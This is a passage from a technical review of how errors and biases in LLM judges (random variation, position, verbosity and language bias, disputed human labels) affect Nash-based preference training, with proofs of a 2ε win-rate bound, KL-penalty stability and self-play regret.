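The error is 0.20 with one query and 0.05 with sixteen, but no number of queries brings it below 0.04. More queries reduce the random error but leave the systematic error unchanged.

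Taking a majority vote, unlike averaging, changes the judge's effective win probability. With eleven votes, this judge's probability of picking y rises from 0.8 to about 0.99, which makes its verdicts more consistent but moves it further from the true 0.6.

Yagubyan measured how often verdicts change by asking two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied at random. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. Most pairs were much more stable, with medians of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight pairs exceeded 20% for each judge.

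Because the order varied, these rates mix random error with position bias. At a temperature of zero, which minimises randomness in a model's output, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to numerical variation on the provider's servers, but if the order still varied, position bias could also have caused some of them.

The judge's answer to a single query matched its majority answer across all 50 queries 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took eleven queries. These figures compare the judge only with itself, so a judge that picked the less popular response all 50 times would score 100%.

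Repeating a query also doesn't remove errors caused by the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning for ten of the pairs, the majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. This error is systematic for developers who use one fixed prompt, but some of it would average out if they varied the wording between queries. Changing the judge matters about as much, since the two models' majority verdicts differed on seven of the 29 pairs.

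Direct scores also vary. Yagubyan puts the margin of error for one score at about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The average difference between the two responses' mean scores was only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, so a single pair of scores would often rank the responses in the wrong order.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task, comparing proposals for AI safety research. It measured how far each model's probability moved when a query was repeated in the same order and when the order was reversed. Claude Fable 5 moved by about 4 percentage points in both cases, so its position bias was negligible. GPT-5.6-luna moved by 8 points on a repeat and 17 on a reversal, and Qwen3.7-Max by 16 and 25. Most of a 25-point change in Qwen's answer can therefore occur without any reversal, so attributing all of it to position bias would overstate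 the bias.

### Bias towards position, elaboration and language

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, measured position and verbosity bias in fifteen judges. They built answers to factual questions from true and false statements, and defined an answer's quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Some answers also contained clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. Each judge compared every pair in sets of 30 answers, in both orders. Xu and colleagues then fitted

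P(first answer wins) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ),

where answer a comes first, θ is an answer's quality, and x is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one. The number c measures the judge's taste for elaboration and κ its taste for the first position. When two answers are equally good and equally elaborate, the first wins with probability σ(κ). Ignoring position, an elaborated answer beats an equally good terse one with probability σ(c).

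| Judge | Sets of answers | c | σ(c) | κ | σ(κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 1.32 | 0.79 | −1.30 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 1.00 | 0.73 | −2.40 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 0.73 | −0.84 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.42 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
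| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Verbosity bias was strong in five cheap judges, including the first four in the table. Xu and colleagues describe it as absent in frontier judges, the most capable ones, which fits GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 well, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a moderate c. Each frontier judge also judged only one to three sets. Most of them identified all five of the best answers in each set, so their bias was too weak to disturb that ranking, but their probabilities may still have been inaccurate.

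The stronger judges still showed position bias. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both favoured the first answer, by more than Llama-3.1-8B did. The direction of the bias can depend on the task or the prompt. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position here, but Yagubyan reports that it favoured the first, with response A winning the majority for 21 of 29 pairs. However, GPT-4o-mini had written every response A, so a preference for its own writing could explain some of Yagubyan's result.

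Position bias pulls probabilities towards one half even after the two orders are averaged. In the earlier blue-sky example it turned 0.70 into 0.66, but a bias as strong as DeepSeek-chat's would turn 0.70 into 0.57. Averaging does not reduce verbosity bias, because the elaborated answer has the same advantage in both orders. If people prefer an elaborated answer to a terse one with probability 0.30, a judge with Llama-3.1-8B's value of c and no other errors assigns that preference a probability of 0.72.

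The word "verbosity" is slightly misleading, because GPT-4o-mini seems to reward the appearance of substance more than length itself. In a separate test with pairs of equal quality, it always chose the more elaborate answer, and it always chose an answer with headings or other markdown formatting over a plain one. But it penalised obvious filler.

Judges can also favour a language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They tested both answer orders for every model except GPT-5.1. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which suggests that they favoured English answers regardless of correctness. The study also examined whether judges favour English because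 it is usually their strongest language and so more predictable to them. It found only a weak relation between predictability and preference, and in the one model examined closely, the language bias remained when predictability was equal.

### Quality or taste in presentation

A judge's comparisons alone are not enough to determine how much of its preference for elaborated answers is bias. Suppose a judge favours an elaborated answer over a terse one by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. The elaborated answer might really be better by 0.5, with no bias from the judge, or it might be worse by 0.8, with the judge adding 1.3 for elaboration.

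More comparisons don't help. Xu and colleagues prove this by adding δx to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c. The log-odds for any pair are then

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ.

For any δ, every verdict has the same probability as before. The data determine only the apparent quality of each answer, θ + cx, up to a constant. Position bias does not have this problem because the same two answers appear in both orders, so κ can change a verdict while everything else stays fixed.

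Xu and colleagues took 48 sets of real judgements, changed c by up to one in either direction, and refitted the quality scores. The log-likelihood stayed the same to four decimal places. The largest sets contained 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but provided no more information about c.

The values of c in the table therefore assume that quality is unrelated to elaboration. This is true in that experiment because Xu and colleagues added the elaborations independently of quality, but it can easily be false for real responses. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, people tended to score longer summaries higher. Correcting for length therefore removed real differences in quality, and the share of the best summaries that the method found fell from 52% to 43%.

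Human labels can separate a judge's biases from the preferences it shares with people. Maia Polo and colleagues model the judge's underlying score for a response as a multiple of the human score plus a weighted sum of features such as length or formatting. They fit this model to human labels, so the weights show which features the judge rewards more or less than people do. By this definition, a judge that favours long answers exactly as much as people do has no length bias, and removing its preference for length would increase its error.

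Another way to estimate c, without human labels, is to show the judge a terse and an elaborated version of the same content. But calling c an error still requires assuming that people would be indifferent between the two versions.

### What a test set can establish

A test set can estimate the average error without an accurate value of P* for any single pair. Two independent people per pair are enough. Let Y₁ be 1 if one person prefers y and 0 otherwise, and define Y₂ in the same way for the other person. Since their answers are independent,

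E[(P̂ − Y₁)(P̂ − Y₂)] = (P̂ − P*)².

Averaging this product over pairs from the chosen distribution estimates the judge's average squared error. With only one label per pair, the average of (P̂ − Y)² also includes the average of P*(1 − P*), which measures disagreement among people, so a large value could come from the judge's error or from that disagreement.

The estimate needs a fairly large number of test pairs. For a perfect judge and pairs with P* = 0.6, the product has a standard deviation of 0.24, so 1,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.008. An average error of 0.1, whose square is 0.01, would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.0024 and the same error is easy to detect.

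Testing a judge on a random sample of pairs cannot show that its uniform error ε, the largest error on any pair, is small. Suppose a judge is off by 0.5 on one pair in 10,000 and perfect on the rest. Its average error is 0.00005, and a random test of 1,000 pairs has a 90% chance of missing every bad pair. The test can only give a lower bound on ε, which is the largest error it finds. Getting an upper bound from tests alone would require checking every pair, which is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

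To extend the result to untested pairs, one has to assume something about how the judge's errors behave, for example that its preferences differ from people's only because of a few known features, as in the model of Maia Polo and colleagues. The results on the tested pairs then limit how large the errors on other pairs can be, as long as the features stay within a known range. But a bias that depends on an unlisted feature could be any size.

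A judge's average error applies only to the distribution of response pairs it was measured on. On LLMBar, a set of response pairs with human verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini picked the better response in 94% of ordinary pairs, but in only 58% of one group where the worse response was designed to look attractive. In that group, it preferred the longer response in 40% of pairs, while people did so in 13%.

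The error can also depend on which model wrote the responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges that marked answers to exam questions as right or wrong. It scored them with Youden's J, the share of right answers marked right plus the share of wrong answers marked wrong, minus one. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. In biology, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. A second judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 and 0.09, so a bias within the Gemma family cannot fully explain the gap. In mathematics, Gemma 4 31B scored about the same on both models' answers, 0.67 and 0.64.

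Training changes the policy's responses. The judge's average error on the reference policy's responses may therefore differ from its average error on the final policy's responses, even if the judge hasn't changed.

### Whose preferences count

All these measures also depend on whose preferences define P*. Suppose 80% of doctors and 40% of patients prefer one answer to a medical question. With equal numbers of each, P* is 0.6, so a judge that reports 0.6 has no error on this pair, but it is off by 0.2 when measured against either group alone. Collecting more labels does not resolve which group should count.

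Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object to comparing judges with majority labels because majority labels discard the views of individual annotators. Their test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the LLM or that person better matches the remaining annotators, with a small allowance for the LLM's lower cost. The LLM passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators. On nine of ten datasets, covering many kinds of labelling task, at least one of six LLMs passed with some prompt.

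A judge can pass this test even if its probabilities aren't close to P*. When P* is 0.6, one person's answer is off by 0.4 or 0.6. Those errors average out across many people chosen at random from the target population, but the judge's systematic error stays the same however often developers query it. A judge can therefore be closer to P* than most individual annotators but further from it than the average of a large group of them.

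TASTE shows how hard it can be to establish what people prefer. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts, and recruited ten AI safety researchers to score them. Four researchers scored the proposals for each prompt, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the preferences implied by one researcher's scores matched those of others only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence.

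Baig and colleagues also examined the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases someone had misread a proposal, which discussion can correct. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about what would work, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty or feasibility differently. Preferences before and after discussion therefore give two different versions of P*, and a judge could be closer to one than the other.

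For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would match these labels 77% of the time. For most pairs, this estimate combines scores from different people for the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

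The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the weakest matched them 41% of the time. Each result has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so only Fable 5 was distinguishably above chance, and only narrowly. The benchmark leaves out pairs that the researcher found close, so these figures don't measure how the models handle near-ties.

Some of the models' error was systematic. When both proposals answered the same prompt, the models' explanations often focused on how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched 31% of labels on these pairs and 69% on pairs that answered different prompts. Hiding the prompt raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-prompt pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

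## How a uniform error bound limits the loss in the final policy

Suppose a judge is never off by more than ten percentage points on any prompt and pair of responses, so its uniform error ε is 0.1. If training reaches the Nash policy of this judge, people will prefer that policy's responses at least 40% of the time against any opponent. The proof is a few lines long and requires no assumptions about how the judge works or which pairs it gets wrong.

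### From single pairs to whole policies

When policies π and π' answer the same prompts, the judge's win rate differs from the true one by the average of its errors on the pairs that come up:

P̂(π ≻ π') − P*(π ≻ π') = E[P̂(y ≻ y' | x) − P*(y ≻ y' | x)].

Every error in this average lies between −ε and ε, so the average does too. The error in the judge's win rate is therefore no larger than the judge's error on its worst pair, whatever mix of responses the policies produce.

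This limits both parts of the duality gap. Take the opponent that does best against π under P*. The judge puts its win rate at most ε lower, and the judge's own maximum is at least that high. The same reasoning applies to π's own worst win rate, so

max P*(π₁ ≻ π) ≤ max P̂(π₁ ≻ π) + ε,

min P*(π ≻ π₂) ≥ min P̂(π ≻ π₂) − ε.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the central bound:

true gap of π ≤ gap of π under the judge + 2ε.

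An exact Nash policy for the judge has a gap of zero under P̂, so its true gap is at most 2ε. The gap is 2w − 1, where w is the best opponent's win rate, so the best opponent wins at most ½ + ε of the time and the policy wins at least ½ − ε. If training stops early, at a gap of g under the judge, the guaranteed win rate falls to ½ − g/2 − ε, which is 37% when g = 0.06 and ε = 0.1.

This guarantee applies equally to every opponent, including the reference policy, so with ε = 0.1 the trained policy could lose 60–40 to the model it started from. Developers can usually rule that out by checking how often the judge prefers the trained policy to the reference policy. If the judge prefers it 75% of the time, people must prefer it at least 65% of the time.

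When there are many prompts, a large judging error on one of them adds little to the gap. The gap is an average over prompts, so the proof also works if ε is the largest error on each prompt, averaged over the prompts. A judge that is off by up to 0.5 on 2% of prompts and by up to 0.05 on the rest has an average of 0.059, which limits the gap to about 0.12. Using the largest error over all prompts, 0.5, would only limit the gap to 1. Within a single prompt, though, the bound still depends on the worst-judged pair, even if the judge is accurate on the others.

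### Two responses that reach the bound

Suppose people prefer response a to response b with probability ½ + ε, but the judge rates the pair as a tie. Every policy is then a Nash policy for the judge, including the one that always answers b. That policy has a true gap of exactly 2ε, since a beats b with probability ½ + ε.

This example uses the worst of many tied policies. A policy that picks a or b with equal probability has a gap of only ε, but randomizing helps less when there are more responses. Suppose the judge rates n responses as equally good, while people prefer one of them to each of the others with probability ½ + ε. Any policy must give at least one of the n responses with probability 1/n or less. If that is the response people prefer, an opponent that always gives it wins with probability at least ½ + (1 − 1/n)ε. The gap is then at least 2(1 − 1/n)ε, or 1.98ε with a hundred responses.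 So a training method can't guarantee a gap much below 2ε unless it also learns about preferences from a source other than the judge, such as human labels.

### Earlier versions of the result

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) used this argument in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* for games whose payoffs they could only estimate by playing them, such as contests between versions of the Go program AlphaGo. They proved that if every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one, then no player at a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game can gain more than 2ε in the true game by switching strategy.

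Applied directly to preferences, their lemma would bound the best opponent's win rate at ½ + 2ε. The bound for the preference game is tighter, at ½ + ε, because a policy playing against itself wins exactly half the time under both P̂ and P*. The judge's error therefore affects only the estimated win rate of a different opponent, which adds one ε instead of two.

*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) showed that, conversely, every equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated one. For a judge, this means the true Nash policy has a gap of at most 2ε under P̂. If developers kept every policy with a judged gap of at most 2ε, they would therefore never discard the true Nash policy, and every policy they kept would have a true gap of at most 4ε.

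In those studies, ε comes from limited sampling and shrinks as the data grow. The same is true of the error in a reward model fitted to preferences. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) derives a uniform error bound that falls in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Querying a prompted judge more often doesn't shrink its systematic error in this way.

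Theoretical work on LLM judges tends not to assume a uniform error bound. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, use the average error over pairs from the reference policy. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closest, assuming that with high probability the judge's score for every response is within δ of the response's true utility. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this implies a uniform bound on the error in the win probabilities. The difference between two scores can be off by at most 2δ, and the slope of the logistic function is at most ¼, so ε is at most δ/2. Scores accurate to within 0.2 would therefore be enough for the 40% guarantee.

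### A different policy with nearly the same win rate

The bound limits how much worse the trained policy can be, but not how different it can be. If people prefer a to b with probability 0.51 and the judge estimates 0.49, the Nash policy changes from always answering a to always answering b. The true gap is still only 0.02, as in the earlier example of a 51–49 split, which is half of what the bound allows for a judge error of 0.02.

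*Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* (2021) proves the general version of this contrast. A small change in payoffs can change the equilibrium, but for any fixed set of strategies, the most any player could gain by switching to a different strategy changes by at most twice the change in payoffs.

In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe "fragile consensus", in which a policy can look optimal while concentrating on responses whose lead is too small to distinguish from noise. A slight change in the preferences then reverses the order. They treat this as a reason to train against a set of plausible preference functions. But when one response beats all the others, a small error can change the Nash policy only if the lead is also small. Suppose people prefer a to every alternative with probability at least ½ + m. If the judge's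 error bound ε is smaller than m, the judge also prefers a to every alternative, so its Nash policy always answers a and there is no loss. For example, with a lead of 0.1, a judge that is never off by more than 0.09 gives the same Nash policy as people's true preferences.

Small leads still matter when the judge's errors are all in the same direction. If 51% of people prefer a terse answer to an elaborate one on every prompt, and the judge puts the figure at 49%, the policy trained on this judge gives the elaborate answer every time. Its gap is still 0.02, but anyone who used the model would notice the difference. The win rate also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If the 51% care a great deal about getting a short answer and the 49% barely mind, the switch does more harm than a gap of 0.02 suggests.

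When the Nash policy mixes several responses, it can change gradually as preferences shift. Munos and colleagues describe a population with three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the types are equally common, the Nash policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time. If one type's share falls by three percentage points and the others make up the difference, the probabilities become about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward instead switches from always giving one response to always giving another as that type's share moves from just below a third to just above it.

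### What a KL penalty adds

The jump from a to b happens because nothing stops the policy from going all the way to whichever side is ahead. A KL penalty of weight τ does stop it. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the condition for the penalised Nash policy in terms of log-probabilities, which makes it easy to compare two preference functions. Let π* now be the penalised Nash policy under P*, and π̂ the one under P̂. For a fixed prompt,

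log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + P*(y ≻ π*)/τ − constant,

log π̂(y) = log π_ref(y) + P̂(y ≻ π̂)/τ − constant.

The two constants may differ, but neither depends on y. Subtract the first line from the second, and the reference policy cancels. Now let d(y) = π̂(y) − π*(y), multiply both sides by d(y), and add up over all responses. Since d sums to zero, the constants disappear too, leaving

KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂) = (1/τ) Σ d(y) [P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P*(y ≻ π*)].

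The bracket compares two win rates that differ in both the preference function and the opponent. To separate these changes, add and subtract P*(y ≻ π̂):

[P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P*(y ≻ π̂)] + [P*(y ≻ π̂) − P*(y ≻ π*)].

The change of opponent contributes Σ d(y) d(y') P*(y ≻ y'), summed over all y and y'. Each pair of responses appears in both orders with the same weight, and the two preference probabilities add up to one, so the sum is ½(Σ d(y))², which is zero. This leaves only the judge's error, which is at most ε for each response and so contributes at most ε Σ|d(y)|. The sum Σ|d(y)| is the L1 distance between the two policies, ‖π̂ − π*‖₁.

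Pinsker's inequality states that a KL divergence is at least half the squared L1 distance. The left-hand side has two of them, so

‖π̂ − π*‖₁² ≤ (ε/τ) ‖π̂ − π*‖₁, and therefore ‖π̂ − π*‖₁ ≤ ε/τ.

The L1 distance ranges from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no response in common. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, the distance is at most 0.2, so the judge's errors can change the probability of any response, or any kind of response, by at most ten percentage points.

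A similar result holds for other penalties. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) compares the equilibria for two contexts, such as two prompts or two groups of users. The distance between the equilibria is at most the change in payoffs divided by the strength of the regularisation.

The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors, as measured in the penalised game. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves that a player's loss relative to the best response is τ times the KL divergence between the player's policy and that best response. It also bounds this divergence by half the square of the largest difference between the two policies' log-odds scores. The scores of the judge's Nash policy and the best response to it under P* differ by at most ε/τ, so the loss is at most ε²/(2τ). The duality gap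 of the penalised game is twice this loss, so it is at most ε²/τ. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, this bound is 0.004, a tenth of 2ε. It is smaller than 2ε only when ε is below 2τ.

### The price of stability

The example with two responses shows the drawback of this stability. If the reference policy gives a and b equally often, the penalised Nash policy gives a with probability σ((p − ½)/τ), where p is the probability that a is preferred to b. The table compares the policy's probability of giving a at the true value, p = 0.51, and at the judge's estimate, p = 0.49. The last column gives the same probability when people clearly prefer a, with p = 0.9.

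| τ | Probability of a under P* | Probability of a under P̂ | L1 distance | Bound ε/τ | Probability of a 90% favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 2 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | 2.00 | 20 | above 0.99 |

At τ = 1 the judge's mistake hardly changes the policy, but the policy also learns very little. On the prompt where nine in ten people prefer one response, the policy gives that response only 60% of the time, and its true gap is 0.32 even with a perfect judge. At τ = 0.1 the policy learns the clear preference and gives the two responses about equally often where the preference is doubtful, which looks like a good compromise.

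The trained policy is less good when the reference policy rarely gives the better response. If people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, but π_ref gives the preferred one only 1% of the time, the trained policy at τ = 0.1 gives it about 36% of the time. Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, the penalised game can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^(1/τ), so a response that is rare enough under π_ref will stay rare however much people like it.

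The win-rate guarantee changes in the same way. Under the judge, the penalised Nash policy gets a payoff of at least ½ against any opponent π'. Moving the KL terms to the other side and allowing for the judge's error gives

P*(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ ½ − ε + τ KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) − τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Against the reference policy the last term is zero, so the guarantee is slightly better than ½ − ε, but it can be much worse against an opponent far from the reference policy. If an opponent always gives the same 100-token response, and the reference policy gives those tokens a geometric mean probability of one half, the opponent's KL divergence from the reference policy is 100 · log 2, or about 69. At τ = 0.01 this subtracts 0.69 from the bound, which leaves no guarantee, while at τ = 0.001 it subtracts only 0.07.

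Long responses are therefore a reason to keep τ small, and developers do. Nan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with KL weights between 0.000625 and 0.0025. The L1 distance can never exceed 2, so the bound ε/τ is informative only if ε is below 2τ, which is 0.005 at the largest of these weights and 0.00125 at the smallest. A real judge is unlikely to be within half a percentage point of the population on every pair. So at the weights used in practice, the stability bound doesn't show whether an imperfect judge and a perfect one would produce similar policies.

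### A cycle in which errors cancel

The loss can also be far smaller than 2ε. Suppose there is no penalty, and people prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.6, and C to A with probability 0.9. The judge picks the majority's choice in every pair but assigns it probability 1, so its probabilities are off by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies the effect of applying a function Ψ to the preference probabilities before solving the game. This judge is a simple case, where Ψ maps probabilities above one half to 1 and those below it to 0.

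In a three-way cycle, the Nash policy gives each response with probability proportional to the margin between the other two, meaning the winner's preference probability minus one half. The true margins are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C, and 0.4 for C over A, so the true Nash policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. B gets the most weight because C's margin over A is the largest. The judge's three margins are equal, so its Nash policy gives each response with probability 1/3.

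Under the true preferences, the responses do as follows against each policy:

| Response | Against the true Nash policy | Against the judge's Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |

C is the strongest opponent against the judge's Nash policy and beats it 60% of the time, so the true gap is 0.2. The uniform error is 0.4, which would allow a gap of up to 0.8.

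The gap is smaller than the bound because the judge's errors are averaged over the policy's responses. The judge overstates C's chances against A by 0.1 and understates its chances against B by 0.4. The policy gives each response a third of the time, so the judge understates C's win rate against the policy by (0.4 − 0.1)/3 = 0.1, and the gap is twice that. To reach the bound, the judge would have to underrate the best opponent by the full 0.4 against every response the policy gives.

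Comparing the two policies directly would not reveal the loss. Each response wins exactly half the time against the true Nash policy, so any mixture of responses, including the judge's Nash policy, also wins half the time. The loss appears only when the opponent exploits the judge's policy, here by always answering C.

The uniform error is also a poor way to rank judges. The judge in the earlier two-to-one cycle got only one pair wrong and had a uniform error of 0.27, compared with 0.4 here, but its Nash policy had a larger true gap, one third. Its error broke the cycle, so the policy always gave the same response, leaving no other responses to average over.

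### How large ε is likely to be

The bound is useful only if the judge's error is at most some small ε on every pair, including unusual ones. The guaranteed win rate is 45% at ε = 0.05 and 25% at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.5, the bound guarantees only that the win rate is at least zero, which is true of any policy.

Several known faults of judges bring ε close to that last figure. *S-SPPO* (2026) traces the collapse of some self-play training runs to preference models that give one response a high probability of winning over another with practically the same meaning. People would split about evenly on such a pair, so a judge that outputs 0.95 is off by 0.45, and the guarantee shrinks to 5%. In the earlier example, verbosity bias turned a true probability of 0.30 into 0.72, an error of 0.42, and a single pair like that limits the guarantee to 8%.

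Average errors support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that GPT-4o's mean squared error was between 0.10 and 0.15 on two standard test sets, depending on the test set and on how the study read the model's scores. On MT-Bench, for example, using GPT-4o's average score instead of its most likely one reduced the error from 0.145 to 0.097 when the model gave no written reasoning. The largest error on a set of pairs is at least the root-mean-square error, which ranges from roughly 0.31 to 0.39 in these results. However, the study compared the judge with recorded labels instead of with P*, so part of the measured error may be disagreement among people.

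A policy can be good even when ε is large. The proof allows for an opponent that the judge underrates by ε against every response the policy gives, and random errors would rarely all favour the policy this way. But judges have consistent biases, and training favours the responses they overrate, so errors in the policy's favour are more likely to remain than errors against it.

The proof uses the judge's error only on pairs with one response from the trained policy and one from its opponent. If the only opponents of interest are a few rival models, developers might get a smaller ε by leaving out all other pairs. But then they don't need a bound, because they can show people both models' responses and measure the win rate directly. The uniform error is useful for opponents that nobody has tested, so it has to cover responses that nobody has seen.

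## How judge error affects convergence during training

The 2ε bound applies to a policy that has reached the judge's Nash policy. Training moves towards that policy over many rounds but usually stops short of it, so the trained policy can lose both because training is unfinished and because the judge makes errors. The bound on the loss from unfinished training shrinks with more rounds, but further training on the same judge does not necessarily reduce the loss from the judge's errors.

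### One round of self-play

In self-play, a policy trains against itself. In round t, developers sample responses from the current policy π_t and ask the judge how often each one beats other responses from π_t. Call this win rate r_t(y) = P̂(y ≻ π_t). The update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its win rate:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η r_t(y)) / Z_t.

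Here η is the learning rate and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula leaves out the prompt because each prompt has its own game.

This update is a form of mirror descent. The new policy maximises its win rate against π_t minus a penalty of KL(π ‖ π_t)/η for moving away from π_t. Without that penalty, the policy would switch entirely to whichever response does best against π_t, and if the preferences form a cycle, it would keep switching forever.

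Suppose π_t gives the short answer to the blue-sky prompt 20% of the time, and the judge prefers the short answer to the long one with probability 0.675. Against π_t, the short answer wins 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.675 = 64% of the time and the long one wins 46.5%. With η = 1, one round multiplies the odds of the short answer by e^(0.64 − 0.465) ≈ 1.19, raising its probability from 20% to 23%. The probability passes 99% after 35 rounds. With the true preference of 0.7, that would take 30 rounds, so this judge's error only slows training. A judge that put the preference at 0.45 would instead push the short answer's probability toward zero.

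Nobody can list every response a language model might give, so developers approximate the update from samples. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) estimates each response's win rate by comparing it with several others. In INPO, short for iterative Nash policy optimisation, Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating win rates altogether. The policy generates pairs of responses, the judge picks a winner w and a loser l, and training minimises a squared loss. Without a KL penalty towards the reference policy, the loss would be

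[log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(π_t(w)/π_t(l)) − η/2]².

A single verdict is a noisy estimate of a response's win rate. Because both responses in a pair come from π_t, the verdicts on a response average out to its win rate against π_t, so the loss has the same minimum as one that uses exact win rates. This equivalence fails for pairs from an older policy, because their verdicts average out to win rates against that policy instead of π_t.

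### Regret and the error floor

Regret is the amount by which the best single response, played in every round, would have outscored the policy. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so after T rounds

Regret_T = max over y of Σ_t [P̂_t(y ≻ π_t) − ½].

The subscript in P̂_t allows the judge to change between rounds, and ε_t is its uniform error in round t.

Now let π̄ be the average of the policies π₁ to π_T. To sample from it, one picks one of the T policies at random and draws a response from that policy. For any response y,

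P*(y ≻ π̄) = (1/T) Σ_t P*(y ≻ π_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t [P̂_t(y ≻ π_t) + ε_t] ≤ ½ + Regret_T/T + mean ε_t.

An opponent can't do better than its best single response, and the duality gap is twice the best opponent's win rate minus one. Therefore

true gap of π̄ ≤ 2 (Regret_T/T + mean ε_t).

With a fixed judge, the second term is the familiar 2ε. The first term measures progress on the judge's game, and the update makes it shrink. To see how fast, suppose training starts with K equally likely responses, and take logarithms of the update:

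ln π_{t+1}(y) = ln π_t(y) + η r_t(y) − ln Z_t.

The win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average ½ under π_t. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, ln Z_t is then at most η/2 + η²/8. Adding up T rounds, and noting that the logarithm of a probability is never positive, gives

Σ_t [r_t(y) − ½] ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of learning rate, η = √(8 ln K/T), makes the average regret at most √(ln K/2T).

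With 100 responses and ε = 0.05, the bound on the true gap is about 0.40 after 100 rounds and 0.13 after 10,000, and it approaches 0.10 as T grows. The bound's two terms are equal near T = 920, where the bound is 0.20, so further training can at most halve it.

A language model starts from its reference policy instead of from 100 equally likely responses, so ln(1/π_ref(y)) replaces ln K, where y is the best opponent's response. For the 100-token response in the previous section, this is about 69, and the two terms become equal only after some 14,000 rounds. Nan and colleagues trained for three rounds, after which the bound is above 1 even with 100 equally likely responses, so it gives no information about policies from such short runs.

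The judge can also prevent any progress. If there are only two responses and the judge rates them as a tie, as in the earlier example that reaches the 2ε bound, each wins half the time and training never changes the policy.

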